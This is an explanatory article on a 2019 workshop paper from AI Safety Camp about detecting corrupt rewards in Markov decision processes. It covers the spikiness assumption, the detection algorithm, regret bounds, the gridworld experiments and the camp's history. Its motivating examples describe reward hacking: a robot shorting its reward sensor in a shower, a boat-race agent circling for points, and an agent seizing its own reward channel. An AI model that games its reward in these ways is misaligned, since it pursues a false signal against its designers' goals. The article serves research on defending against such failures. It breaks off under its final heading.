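# "Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes": the paper and its use as evidence for AI Safety Camp

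## What problem does the paper address, and how did it come out of AI Safety Camp?

*Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (2019) is a workshop paper by Jason Mancuso, Tomasz Kisielewski, David Lindner and Alok Singh. It is about how a computer program that learns from rewards might still learn the right behaviour when some of the rewards it sees are false. The authors began the work at AI Safety Camp (AISC), a programme in which newcomers work in teams on AI safety projects. The camp has since cited the paper in its appeals for funding.

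### Learning from a faulty sensor

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. The standard mathematical model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each state, and a transition function T(s′ | s, a) giving the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. A policy is a rule for choosing actions.

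In this model, the reward is assumed to be correct. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) studied what happens when it is not, in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. One of their examples is a household robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then shows the maximum reward. Suppose the house has three rooms, and each step the robot spends in the kitchen is worth 0.8 to the designers, in the hall 0.3 and in the shower 0. The sensor shows the correct values in the kitchen and the hall, but it shows 1 in the shower.

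The value to the designers is the true reward, R, and the sensor reading is the observed reward, C. A robot that maximises C goes to the shower and stays. Over 100 steps it collects an observed reward of 100 and a true reward of 0, while a robot in the kitchen would have earned a true 80. Those lost 80 points are the regret of the shower policy: the true reward lost by following a given policy instead of the best one. If G(π) is the true reward that policy π can expect to collect over a fixed number of steps, then

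Reg(π) = max G(π′) − G(π), with the maximum taken over all policies π′.

Most reinforcement learning methods tolerate a noisy reward, because errors in both directions average out over many visits. The shower sensor errs in the same direction every time, so more visits reinforce the robot's false estimate. Everitt and colleagues grouped several known failures under this kind of error. In a boat-racing game, an agent learned to get a high score by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets, while losing every race. A more capable agent might take control of its own reward channel, which researchers call wireheading. An agent that learns by watching a person might misread that person's actions in a particular state.

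They model all these cases as a corrupt reward MDP (CRMDP), an ordinary MDP with an added corruption function that turns each state's true reward into the observed one. Mancuso and colleagues leave out this function and attach the observed reward C directly to the MDP, which the 2017 paper had already noted is equivalent. A state is corrupt if C differs from the true reward R there, and clean otherwise.

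### Why the general problem has no solution

The robot's difficulty goes deeper than a bad sensor. Suppose it has visited all three rooms and recorded every reading. At least two different worlds fit its records equally well:

| Room | Observed reward C | True reward R in world 1 | True reward R in world 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Hall | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Shower | 1 | 0 | 1 |

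World 1 is the house described above. In world 2, the shower reading is correct and the other two are false. The readings are the same in both worlds, so any policy produces the same behaviour in both. But the true rewards for each room add up to 1 across the two worlds, so the more reward a policy earns in one world, the less it earns in the other.

Over 100 steps, any policy's true rewards in the two worlds sum to 100. The best possible totals are 80 in world 1 and 100 in world 2, which sum to 180. The policy's two regrets therefore always sum to 80, so at least one must be 40 or more. Staying in the kitchen gives a regret of 0 in world 1 and 80 in world 2, and staying in the shower gives the reverse. Choosing between the rooms by coin toss gives an expected regret of 40 in each world, and no policy has a lower worst-case regret.

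Everitt and colleagues proved the general version and named it a No Free Lunch theorem after earlier results in optimisation. If rewards run from 0 to 1 in even steps, and every true reward function and corruption function is possible, then any policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy. The proof applies the flip in the table to each world, replacing R with 1 − R and adjusting the corruption so that the observations stay the same.

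They did not find this surprising, because if the corruption can take any form, the observed reward carries no information about the true reward. They concluded that the relation between the two had to be stated precisely. Every positive result in this area, including the 2019 paper's, has to specify such a relation, and its value depends on the relation it assumes.

Some obvious assumptions about the corruption do not solve the problem. One is that observed and true rewards never differ by more than a small amount, which is false in all the motivating examples. Another is that at most q states are corrupt. This is not enough even in an easy environment, where the agent can reach every state, can stay wherever it likes and has plenty of truly rewarding states to choose from. Everitt and colleagues constructed such environments, with as few as two corrupt states, in which an agent that maximises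 observed reward has an average regret per step of 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of states that might be corrupt. That is almost the maximum when n is large. Even an agent that uses the observed reward only as evidence, and tries to maximise the true reward given its beliefs, can do just as badly. Once it has seen every state, it settles on the one that looks best and gets no further data that could reveal that this state is corrupt.

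### Two ways out, and the gap between them

The 2017 paper offered two remedies, the first of which is richer data. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns the reward of a state only while it is in that state, so the robot can check the shower only from inside the shower, where its sensor fails. In what the authors call decoupled reinforcement learning, the agent can also receive information about the rewards of states it is not in. For example, the robot might stand in the kitchen and ask a person how valuable showering is.

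This lets the agent cross-check rewards. If at most q states are corrupt, and the agent can observe each state's reward either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q different states, it learns the whole true reward function in finite expected time. A reading from a safe state is correct, and at most q of the more than 2q other readings are wrong, so a majority vote gives the right answer. Everitt and colleagues judged that occasional careful human evaluations could meet this observation requirement, as could stories that describe the value of many situations. Learning from a person's actions was a borderline case, because those actions mostly give information about nearby states. The remedy requires a second source of information, and they conceded that agents with such sources are often much harder to build.

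Their other remedy, quantilisation, needs no extra data. The agent visits every state, lists those whose observed reward reaches some threshold δ, picks one of them at random and stays there. If corrupt states are rare and rewarding ones common, the pick is probably clean. A higher threshold means more reward if the pick is clean, but it also shortens the list, which raises the chance of a corrupt pick. If q of the |S| states are corrupt, the best compromise is δ = 1 − √(q/|S|), and the average regret per step is then at most 1 − (1 − √(q/|S|))². If one state in a thousand is corrupt, this bound is about 0.06.

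Everitt and colleagues tried this in a gridworld, a small board of tiles on which an agent moves. One tile had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0, and one, two or four goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9. They ran each agent 100 times for a million steps. With four goals, Q-learning, a standard method, averaged an observed reward of 0.92 and a true reward of 0.009, while the best quantilising agent averaged a true reward of 0.77. With one goal, the best quantilising agent averaged only 0.38, with a standard deviation of 0.35 between runs.

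The method produces that spread because a quantilising agent never learns which states are corrupt, and in an unlucky run it picks the bad tile and stays there. The simple guarantee also requires that the agent can remain in any state it chooses, which its authors admitted is rarely true outside toy problems. They described their more general version as unsuitable for practical use.

Mancuso and colleagues looked for another set of assumptions under which an agent can solve the problem from the observed reward alone, without a human evaluator or other second source of information. They assumed that the true reward changes gradually between neighbouring states and that false rewards stand out from their surroundings as spikes. Under these assumptions, an agent might be able to identify the corrupt states and avoid them, instead of relying on chance.

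### From a camp near Prague to a workshop in Macao

The project suited the camp's design. In the original proposal, *AI Safety Research Camp* (2018), the organisers wanted questions that a small team could make progress on quickly, and suggested looking for them in the "further work" and "open questions" sections of recent papers. They accepted that this would favour incremental research, because the camp was partly meant to produce new researchers who might take larger risks later. They also described a hypothetical success in which a team writes code for safety gridworlds, shares it publicly, takes advice from established researchers, drafts a paper at the camp and gets it into a workshop.

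The second edition, AISC2, ran from 4 to 14 October 2018 in Louti, near Prague. According to the announcement, *What is the AI Safety Camp?*, participants would prepare online for seven weeks in groups of three to five, then spend ten intensive days together. Attendance was free. Each team was to produce a research paper, a long blog post or a code repository, and the suggested topics included wireheading. By AI Safety Camp's own figures, 57 people applied, the organisers accepted 37, and 27 took part in ten teams.

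Mancuso, Kisielewski, Lindner and Singh were the team "Corrupt Reward MDPs". In its list of outputs, AI Safety Camp credits them with the paper and a code repository, *safe grid agents*. The repository contains tools for training agents in gridworlds, including some that learn from occasional evaluations, as in the first of the 2017 remedies. It relies on a companion package, *safe grid gym*, which connects DeepMind's safety gridworlds to a common programming interface and adds some toy environments.

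In anonymous feedback that AI Safety Camp collected from 21 participants, the ten-day in-person sprint averaged 4.48 out of 5 and the online preparation 3.33. "Hard to do math over the internet!" one person wrote. Another gave "proving our theorem!" as the best moment of the camp, though the form does not identify the team. A third told prospective applicants to expect presentable but not publishable results by the end of the camp, and said the results would be worth developing afterwards if they chose the project well.

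The corrupt-reward team did continue. Mancuso and colleagues write in their acknowledgements that they did "a significant portion" of the work at the "2nd AI Safety Camp", which implies that they did some of it at other times, though they don't say exactly how much. The camp's list also places both the code and the paper under AISC2. The first camp had brought five different teams to Gran Canaria in April 2018. Linda Linsefors helped to found that camp and co-wrote a report describing it.

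The four authors also thank Victoria Krakovna, Tom Everitt, Rohin Shah, Jan Leike and Geoffrey Irving for feedback. Krakovna and Everitt had co-written the 2017 paper that defined the problem. None of the newcomers gave an AI safety organisation as an affiliation. Mancuso was at Dropout Labs and Singh at Terrafuse, both companies, Lindner was at ETH Zürich, and Kisielewski worked independently.

They posted the paper on the preprint server arXiv on 30 June 2019, eight and a half months after the camp ended. It then appeared at AISafety, a workshop held in Macao on 11 and 12 August alongside the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI). Espinoza, Yu and colleagues (2019) edited the workshop's volume, *Proceedings of the Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2019*, which went online on 30 July. dblp's *AISafety@IJCAI 2019* lists 13 papers in four sessions and seven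 more as posters. The spiky-corruption paper was in the session on reinforcement learning safety, with one paper led by Krakovna and another led by Everitt. The workshop's call for papers described the format as short pitches followed by a shared panel.

The paper got a place in a session, which ranked it above the posters, but it was still a workshop paper and not part of the main conference. It built on a paper by Everitt and colleagues, the short version of which did appear in the main IJCAI proceedings in 2017.

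## How does the method find the false rewards?

The method compares the observed reward in each state with those in nearby states. If the true reward changes gradually, a reading of 11 next to a reading of 6 means at least one of them is false, and a reading that conflicts with many others is more likely to be the false one. Mancuso and colleagues turned this idea into a definition and an algorithm, and proved that the algorithm finds exactly the corrupt states whenever the definition holds.

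### Wrong labels and fair decisions

*Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* takes its inspiration from research on classifiers, programs that learn to label examples such as photographs. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, showed how much random error these programs can tolerate. For every correctly labelled image of a handwritten digit, they added 100 randomly labelled ones, and a neural network trained on the mixture still reached 91% accuracy on clean test images. The random labels largely cancelled out. This result depends on the errors being random rather than chosen by an adversary.

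It also matters where the errors are. Drory, Avidan and colleagues (2018), in *The Resistance to Label Noise in K-NN and CNN*, changed 20% of the digit labels. The network's accuracy stayed close to 100% when they scattered the errors at random, but fell to about 80% when they concentrated them among similar images. A network tends to predict the most common label among similar training examples, so the correct labels around an isolated error outnumber it, but in a cluster the errors outnumber the correct labels. Their example of clustered errors is a person who labels every poodle a cat.

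The mathematical form came from work on fairness. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) requires classifiers to treat similar people similarly. It assumes a distance between every two people and requires that their outcome probabilities differ by no more than that distance. This is a Lipschitz condition. Mancuso and colleagues apply it to the reward function, so that the true rewards of two states differ by no more than the distance between the states.

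*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) had already used smooth rewards for safety. Its agent could infer from measurements in one state that nearby states were safe to enter. The measurements were noisy, but the problem did not include corrupt rewards.

### The definition of a Spiky CRMDP

A Spiky CRMDP is a CRMDP with a metric d for the distance between any two states and a Lipschitz violation measure LV. LV(x, A) measures how strongly the observed reward of state x breaks the Lipschitz condition against the states in a set A. This value is never negative, and adding states to A never lowers it.

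Let S be the set of all states, N the clean ones and K the corrupt ones. The definition makes three assumptions:

1. Existence: N is not empty, so at least one state is clean.
2. Smoothness: |R(x) − R(y)| ≤ d(x, y) for all states x and y. The true reward obeys the Lipschitz condition everywhere, including in the corrupt states.
3. Spikiness: LV(x, N) > LV(y, S) for every corrupt x and every clean y. Each corrupt state scores higher than any clean state.

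The spikiness assumption requires a corrupt state to have a high score from its clashes with clean states alone. A clean state's score, however, includes every clash with a corrupt neighbour.

Mancuso and colleagues propose two ways to calculate the score. Say that two states conflict if their observed rewards differ by more than the distance between them. The number of Lipschitz violations (NLV) is the count of conflicts:

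NLV(x, A) = the number of states y in A for which |C(x) − C(y)| > d(x, y).

The total Lipschitz violation (TLV) also takes account of their size:

TLV(x, A) = the sum, over all y in A, of max{0, |C(x) − C(y)| − d(x, y)}.

These are the versions for a finite set of states that all count equally. The paper allows other weightings.

The paper's formula for TLV has "min" where the one above has "max", which must be a misprint. With "min", every conflict would contribute zero and every pair in agreement zero or less, so the score could never be positive and would tend to fall as A grew. That contradicts both the definition of LV and the paper's description of TLV as adding up the sizes of the violations.

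Under either measure, a corrupt state needs at least two clean states to contradict it. With only one, there would be no way to tell which of the two conflicting states was corrupt. The three-room house with the faulty shower sensor fails this test. Its true rewards are 0.8 in the kitchen and 0 in the shower, so smoothness puts those rooms at least 0.8 apart. Their observed rewards, 0.8 and 1, differ by only 0.2, so they don't conflict. Only the hall can contradict the shower, so no choice of distance makes the house spiky.

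### The algorithm on a small grid

Algorithm 1 takes the observed reward of every state and the distance between every pair. It then works as follows:

1. Start with an empty set F of flagged states.
2. Score every state against all the others, and sort the states from the highest score to the lowest.
3. Take the next state on the list and score it again, this time leaving out the states already in F.
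4. If the new score is above zero, add the state to F and return to step 3. If it is zero, stop and report F as the set of corrupt states.

The order stays fixed after step 2. Only the score in step 3 changes, as flagged states drop out of the comparison.

Mancuso and colleagues tested the method on a 5-by-5 gridworld called Corners. The goal is in the top left and the agent starts in the bottom right. The true reward of a cell is 10 minus the larger of its row distance and its column distance from the goal, so it falls from 10 at the goal to 6 along the far edges. In the top right and bottom left corners, the agent sees 11 instead of the true 6. The distance between two cells is the Manhattan distance, the number of horizontal and vertical steps between them.

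The paper does not print the violation scores, but readers can calculate them by hand from the grid. Each entry below gives a cell's observed reward, with its number of conflicts in brackets.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 10 (0) | 9 (0) | 8 (1) | 7 (1) | 11 (8) |
| Row 2 | 9 (0) | 9 (0) | 8 (0) | 7 (1) | 6 (1) |
| Row 3 | 8 (1) | 8 (0) | 8 (0) | 7 (1) | 6 (1) |
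| Row 4 | 7 (1) | 7 (1) | 7 (1) | 7 (0) | 6 (1) |
| Row 5 | 11 (8) | 6 (1) | 6 (1) | 6 (1) | 6 (2) |

The top right corner shows 11 and the cell to its left shows 7. Their difference of 4 is larger than the distance of 1 between them, so they conflict, with an excess of 3. The goal shows 10, a difference of only 1 over a distance of 4, so it doesn't conflict with the corner. The start cell shows 6, a difference of 5 over a distance of 4, so it does conflict, with an excess of 1. In total, the corner has eight conflicts, and their excesses add up to 17. By symmetry, the bottom left corner has the same scores.

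Clean cells never conflict with one another, because their observed rewards are true and the true reward is smooth. A clean cell can therefore have at most two conflicts, one with each false corner, and only the start cell has both. The highest TLV of any clean cell is 4, at the cell directly below the top right corner and its mirror image beside the bottom left corner. The grid is spiky by either measure, because each false corner has 8 conflicts and a TLV of 17, while no clean cell has more than 2 conflicts or a TLV above 4.

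The algorithm ranks the cells by this count, which puts the two corners first. It flags one corner, then scores the other against the remaining cells. The corners show the same reward and do not conflict with each other, so the second still has eight conflicts, and the algorithm flags it too. The start cell is next. Both of its conflicts were with the corners, so its score is now zero and the algorithm stops. F then contains exactly the two false cells.

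### Why it finds exactly the corrupt states

The paper's Proposition 1 states that Algorithm 1 returns the set of corrupt states in any Spiky CRMDP. The proof is short, and each assumption has a particular role in it.

Spikiness puts all the corrupt states first in the list. A corrupt state x has LV(x, S) ≥ LV(x, N), because adding states to the comparison never lowers a score, and spikiness makes LV(x, N) higher than the score of any clean state.

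It also prevents the algorithm from stopping too early. While corrupt states remain on the list, the algorithm has flagged only other corrupt states, so all of N is still in the comparison. The next corrupt state's new score is therefore at least LV(x, N). Since at least one clean state exists and its score is not negative, LV(x, N) is above zero, and the algorithm flags the state.

Once the algorithm has flagged every corrupt state, only clean states remain, and their observed rewards are their true rewards. Because true rewards are smooth, no two of these states conflict, so the first clean state on the list scores zero and the algorithm stops. This step requires LV to be zero when there are no conflicts. The definition does not include this requirement, but NLV and TLV both meet it.

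The No Free Lunch theorem does not contradict this result, because the three assumptions rule out most of the worlds that the theorem covers.

Research on testing whether a function is smooth also helps explain the assumptions. *Optimal bounds for monotonicity and Lipschitz testing over hypercubes and hypergrids* (2012) uses a graph with a line between each pair of conflicting points. The minimum number of values one would have to change to make the function smooth equals the size of the smallest set of points that touches every line. In a Spiky CRMDP scored by NLV, the corrupt states are that set.

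Mancuso and colleagues do not make this connection, but a counting argument proves it. Suppose someone trusts k of the corrupt states. They must then distrust every clean state that conflicts with any of them. Let D be the largest number of conflicts that any clean state has. Each of the k corrupt states has more than D conflicts with clean states, so together they have more than kD. Each clean state accounts for at most D of these, so trusting k corrupt states means distrusting more than k clean ones. Spikiness therefore guarantees that the explanation with the fewest errors is the correct one.

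### When the distance is wrong

The proof takes the distance function as given. In Corners, multiplying every distance by the same number without changing the rewards shows how much depends on the distance function. These figures are also derived from the grid and use the count of conflicts.

| Distances multiplied by | Conflicts of each false corner | Most conflicts of any clean cell | Cells the algorithm flags |
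|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 19 | 18 | Both corners, then the goal and other clean cells |
| 1 | 8 | 2 | Both corners |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Both corners |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Both corners |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | Depends on how it breaks ties |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | None |

The method tolerates some error in the distances and still works when they are three times too large. At four times, each corner conflicts only with the neighbour that shows 6, and the two have equal scores. If the algorithm takes the neighbour first, it flags a clean cell and removes the corner's only conflict. At five times, a jump from 6 to 11 between adjacent cells is within the allowed limit, so the algorithm reports that nothing is corrupt, just as it would if every reward were true.

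Distances that are too small cause the opposite error. At half the original distances, a true difference of 1 between adjacent cells breaks the condition. The goal, which is the most valuable cell in the grid, then conflicts with 18 other clean cells, and the algorithm flags it as false immediately after the corners.

Even with the original distances, a false reward can escape detection if the rewards around it rise gradually towards it. Suppose the sensor also inflates the eight clean cells that conflict with the top right corner, to 10 at one step from the corner, 9 at two steps, 8 at three and 7 at four. All the conflicts around that corner disappear. The algorithm flags the bottom left corner, which still stands out, but misses the nine false cells in and around the top right one. The larger corruption is harder to detect because the false cells don't conflict with one another. Drory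 and colleagues found a similar weakness in classifiers, which withstood scattered errors but not concentrated ones.

This limits the kinds of reward error the method can address. A sensor that short-circuits at one spot might produce a spike, but a mistaken objective that overvalues a whole region would not if the readings rise steadily towards the region's centre. The true reward can also change abruptly, as when a robot is safe at the top of a staircase but would fall if it moved one step further. The designer would have to set the distance between those two positions large enough to allow the drop in reward, and a false reward of the same size could then go unnoticed between them.

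The designer therefore supplies knowledge to the method through the distance function. The designer has to know how quickly the true reward can change between any two states, but doesn't have to mark individual rewards as true or false. Mancuso and colleagues acknowledge that the distance is closely linked to the reward. If the designer rescales the reward, for example by counting in cents instead of dollars, the distance has to change by the same factor. Dwork and colleagues had the same difficulty in their work on fairness, and said that justifying access to the distance was one of the most challenging aspects of their framework. They suggested that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation propose one.

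### Could an agent learn the distance?

Mancuso and colleagues suggest that a program might learn the distance from data. They cite existing methods for learning distances between states and name learning d from an agent's experience as a priority for future work, but they do not attempt it in this paper.

One obstacle is that a common way to define such distances uses the reward itself. Under a bisimulation metric, two states are close if they give similar rewards and lead to similar futures. *Learning Task Belief Similarity with Latent Dynamics for Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a standard version, which for a fixed policy is

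d(x, y) = |R(x) − R(y)| + γW(x, y),

where W measures how much the likely next states differ and γ sets the weight of that difference. Neither γ nor W is negative. An agent in a CRMDP sees only C, so it would have to put C in place of R. The distance between two states would then always be at least |C(x) − C(y)|, and no pair could ever conflict. A false spike would increase its own distance from its neighbours by exactly enough to hide itself.

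The reward term is still standard. *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) includes it and requires its weight to be above zero. Luo, Ni and colleagues compared five methods across 370 task configurations in *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (2025), and all five include the term. They found that these distances are still hard to estimate accurately. When they isolated the effect of learning the distance, it made only a marginal difference to how well a program filtered out distractions, which is an easier task than detecting false rewards.

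An agent could instead base the distance only on how states connect, for example on the number of steps between them. The Manhattan distance in Corners does this. Someone must still decide how much the true reward can change in one step, and they cannot determine that from the false readings. They could determine it from rewards that a person has checked, but the method was meant to work without a second source of information.

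## Can an agent then learn the right behaviour?

When the algorithm flags a reading as false, the agent still doesn't know the state's true reward. Mancuso and colleagues use the smoothness assumption again to limit what that reward can be, based on the clean states around the corrupt one. An agent that assumes the lowest reward within those limits can often still learn the best behaviour.

### What the clean states reveal about a corrupt one

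The true reward of a corrupt state x can differ from the reward of a clean state y by at most the distance between them. Each clean state therefore gives a range for R(x), and the true value has to lie in all of these ranges at once. This gives a lower and an upper bound:

L(x) = the largest value of C(y) − d(x, y) over all clean states y

U(x) = the smallest value of C(y) + d(x, y) over all clean states y

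In the Corners grid, the top right corner shows a false 11 instead of its true value, 6. The cell to its left shows 7 and is one step away, so the corner's true value must be between 6 and 8. The cell below shows 6, which puts it between 5 and 7. Together they give a lower bound of 6 and an upper bound of 7, and no other clean cell narrows the range.

The bounds get looser if the designer overstates the distances in the distance function to allow for error. When every distance is three times too large, Algorithm 1 still finds both false corners, but the corner's range widens to between 4 and 9.

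### From the bounds to a limit on regret

Suppose the agent keeps the observed reward in every clean state and uses the lower bound L in every corrupt one. Let π̂ be the policy that collects the most of this cautious reward. Proposition 2 limits its regret by the gap between the bounds, and the reasoning takes three steps:

1. The cautious reward is never higher than the true reward, so π̂ truly earns at least its cautious total.
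2. No policy has a higher cautious total than π̂, and that includes the truly best policy, π*.
3. The cautious total of π* falls short of its true total only when it visits corrupt states, and by at most U(x) − L(x) on each visit to x.

Putting these together,

Reg(π̂) ≤ the sum, over all corrupt states x, of n(x) × (U(x) − L(x)),

where n(x) is the number of times π* can expect to visit x.

Proposition 3 covers the case in which some optimal policy avoids every corrupt state. For that policy, n(x) is zero for every corrupt state x, so the sum is zero and π̂ has no regret. The lower bound matters here because an agent that assumed the upper bound might overvalue a corrupt state and abandon an optimal route that avoids it.

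The condition in Proposition 3 concerns the optimal policy, which the agent doesn't know in advance, but in Corners the bounds are tight enough to check the condition. Going from the start to the goal takes eight steps, and the best route earns 64 in an episode of that length. If the false corner were worth its upper bound of 7, the best route through it would earn 59. The optimal policy therefore avoids the corner whatever its true reward is, and someone with only the readings and the distances could work this out.

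### How much the propositions prove

In the abstract, Mancuso and colleagues write that they "fully characterize the regret bound" of a Spiky CRMDP, but in the body they call the bound "not particularly useful as a theoretical result". The second description is more accurate, because the size of the gap depends on the distances and readings in each environment, so the proposition gives no general figure for how well an agent will do.

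The bound can also be far from the best an agent could achieve. For example, a corridor might have three rooms, each one step from the next, with observed rewards of 6, 11 and 6. The middle reading conflicts with the other two, which don't conflict with each other, so the corridor is spiky and Algorithm 1 flags the middle room. That room's true reward can be anything from 5 to 7.

The cautious agent treats the middle room as worth 5 and stays in a side room. If the middle room is really worth 7, the agent loses 1 on every step, or 100 over 100 steps. The formula in Proposition 2 allows a loss of 200. An agent that tossed a coin at the start to choose between staying in the middle room and staying in a side room would have an expected regret of at most 50. No policy has a lower worst-case expected regret, because each step in the middle room loses 1 if it is worth 5, and each step elsewhere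 loses 1 if it is worth 7.

The same corridor example also shows a limit to the abstract's claim that "the environment is solvable" if the corruption is sufficiently spiky. The agent can identify the false reading with certainty and still be unable to tell which room is best. Finding the optimal policy requires a further condition, such as an optimal route that avoids the corrupt states or bounds that happen to meet.

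The authors suggest using the bounds to decide which rewards to ask a supervisor about. The agent has no reason to ask where L and U are equal, because it already knows the true reward there. If they are far apart, as in the corridor, one answer could settle which behaviour is right. This would combine detection with the richer data of decoupled reinforcement learning, and the supervisor would not have to check states at random.

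The team's code has some of what such a combination would need. According to the instructions in *safe grid agents*, each semi-supervised agent must have one function for querying a stronger agent and another for learning the probability that a state is corrupt.

The width of the gap is only a rough guide to which states are worth asking about. The false corner in Corners has a gap of 1, but no answer about it could change the best route, because the corner would not be worth visiting even if its value were 7. A better rule would also consider whether the state could lie on an optimal path.

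### Detecting false rewards during training

Algorithm 1 needs the observed reward of every state before it starts. In a larger environment, an agent would have to start learning long before it had seen every state, so Mancuso and colleagues also give an online version, Algorithm 2. After the agent plays an episode, the algorithm looks for corrupt states among those the agent visited and corrects the rewards of the states it flags. The agent then updates its policy. Because only the rewards change, the method should work with any common learning algorithm.

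The online version has less evidence to work with. A corrupt state that stands out against the whole grid might not stand out against the few states in one episode. The authors therefore replace the spikiness assumption with a stronger one, which they number 3′. It requires that on every trajectory τ,

LV(x, the clean states in τ) > LV(y, all the states in τ)

for every corrupt state x and every clean state y on that trajectory.

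Whether Corners meets this condition depends on how the score treats repeated visits. Take an agent that goes straight up the right-hand edge into the false corner and stays there by pushing against the wall. In eight steps it passes through three clean cells and then records the corner's reading five times. Counting the start cell as well, the conflicts are:

| | Counting every visit | Counting each cell once |
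|---|---|---|
| False corner, against clean cells | 4 | 4 |
| Each clean cell, against all cells | 5 | 1 |

If every visit counts, the assumption fails, and Algorithm 1 would start with the clean cells. It would flag all four, which would remove every conflict the corner had, and then stop without flagging the corner. The lower bounds of the three cells on the way to the corner, calculated from the corner's 11, would be 8, 9 and 10, so replacing their true rewards of 6 with these bounds would make the route look even better. The total violation measure, TLV, fails in the same way, because the corner scores 10 and the clean cell below it scores 20.

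The failure comes from the behaviour the method is meant to prevent. An agent that finds a false reward tends to stay with it, and each further step there adds another conflict to every clean cell the agent passed on the way.

Counting each cell once avoids this, and the assumption then holds on every eight-step episode from the usual start. No such episode can reach both false corners, so a clean cell has at most one conflict. A corner that the agent reaches has at least two, because any route into it passes through a cell two steps away and then a cell one step away, and both conflict with it. Counting each cell once is also the natural reading of the definition of LV, which compares a state with a set, because a set contains each member only once. But a program that processes an episode step by step could easily count visits instead.

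The starting point matters too. An agent that started in the cell below the corner, moved up and stayed there would have seen only two cells. Each would conflict only with the other, so the agent could not tell from the episode which one's reward was false.

### The two gridworld experiments

The authors tested the online method with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard learning algorithm that improves a policy through limited changes. They compared ordinary PPO learning from the observed reward, PPO with the new detection method, and an agent that learned from the true reward, which showed what was possible without corruption. They used the Corners grid and a second grid, OnTheWay, which has corrupt cells in its interior, on the way to the goal.

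Ordinary PPO reached an observed reward of 73 but a true reward of only 48. The agent with the new method reached the optimal true reward of 64. To do so, it used 1.81 times as many episodes as the agent given the true reward on one grid and 2.08 times as many on the other.

Eight-step episodes in Corners reproduce all three totals, if the agent collects the reward of each cell it enters:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Total |
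|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route to the false corner, observed | 6 | 6 | 6 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 73 |
| Route to the false corner, true | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 48 |
| Best route to the goal, true | 6 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 10 | 64 |

The ordinary agent therefore learned the best possible policy for the reward it saw, but this was also the worst possible policy for the true reward, since no cell in the grid is worth less than 6. The agent with the new method had the same readings and went to the goal. That would be hard to explain if the code had counted every visit, because the run into the corner would have kept its observed 73.

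Avoiding this failure is worth the extra episodes. The agent may need them because the evidence about a state depends on the route taken to it. If the agent reaches the false corner along the right-hand edge, it has passed only cells worth 6, which give the corner a lower bound of 5. If it arrives along the top row, past the cell worth 7, the lower bound is 6. The agent may therefore see the reward of the same cell change between episodes.

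### Two inconsistencies in OnTheWay

The figures for the second grid are less consistent than those for the first. The paper prints a true reward of 6 in the inner corrupt cells, the same as in the false corners of the first grid. Each of these cells has one clean neighbour with a reward of 9 and another with a reward of 7. Smoothness requires the cell's true reward to be within 1 of both, so it must be 8. With a 6 there, the grid is not a Spiky CRMDP and the paper's guarantees don't apply to it.

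The reported totals also don't fit either value for the inner cells. If those cells are worth 8, an optimal route through one of them has a true total of 64. Its observed total should be 67, because the sensor shows 11 in that cell instead of 8, but the paper gives the observed total as 64. If they are worth 6, as printed, the same route has a true total of 62, which also differs from the reported result.

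Two small slips could explain both. The authors may have copied the 6 from the corners when they drew the grid, and they may have added up the corrected rewards instead of the sensor's readings to get the total of 64. An inner cell's lower and upper bounds are both 8, so the correction would restore its true value exactly. In that case the method would have worked as intended, and Proposition 2 would guarantee no regret even on a route that crosses a corrupt cell.

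It is also possible that the environment itself contained the wrong value. The source code and training logs could show whether it did, but the published instructions do not. The instructions in *safe grid agents* explain how to train an agent on a boat-race environment but give no commands or logs for these two grids, and the description of *safe grid gym* mentions only "additional toy environments". Until someone checks the code, the inconsistencies are a reason to give more weight to Corners, where the numbers agree, but not to reject the result.

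### How far two small grids can take the argument

The experiments show that an agent can detect corruption while it learns. This was not obvious from the proofs, because Proposition 1 assumes that the algorithm has every reading from the start, while the PPO agent had to gather its evidence as it learned. In Corners, the method also clearly outperforms quantilisation, the earlier remedy that picks at random among states with high observed rewards. With a threshold of 9, a quantilising agent would choose among six cells, two of them false, and would earn an average true reward of 8.2 per step once it had settled. No other threshold would give it more in this grid, whereas an agent that can rule out the false corners can settle at the goal and earn 10.

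But the authors supplied the distance by hand, and it fits the rewards perfectly. One step in Corners never changes the true reward by more than 1, which is the most the Manhattan distance allows. The experiments could not test what happens when a designer has to guess how quickly the true reward changes.

The fit also leaves no room for noise. Many neighbouring clean cells differ by exactly 1, so if a sensor showed 7.1 instead of 7 beside a cell showing 6, the two would conflict even though neither was seriously corrupt. Larger distances would allow for such errors, but they would also widen the bounds and let smaller spikes go undetected.

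The approach is also untested in large environments. A grid of 25 cells has 300 pairs of states to compare, but an environment with a million states has about 500 billion. Algorithm 2 reduces the work by comparing only the states within an episode, which is at most 36 pairs in eight steps. But it needs assumption 3′ to hold on every trajectory, including the short and repetitive ones that an untrained agent produces. A designer can check this by hand in a 25-cell grid, but would have to assume it in a larger environment, without knowing which states are corrupt.

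## How was the paper received, and what does it show about the camp's impact?

The paper had little visible influence on later research. At least one later paper cites it, but there is no sign that anyone developed the spiky assumption further. AI Safety Camp still listed it in two successive appeals to donors as one of seven papers that came out of the camp.

### One confirmed citation

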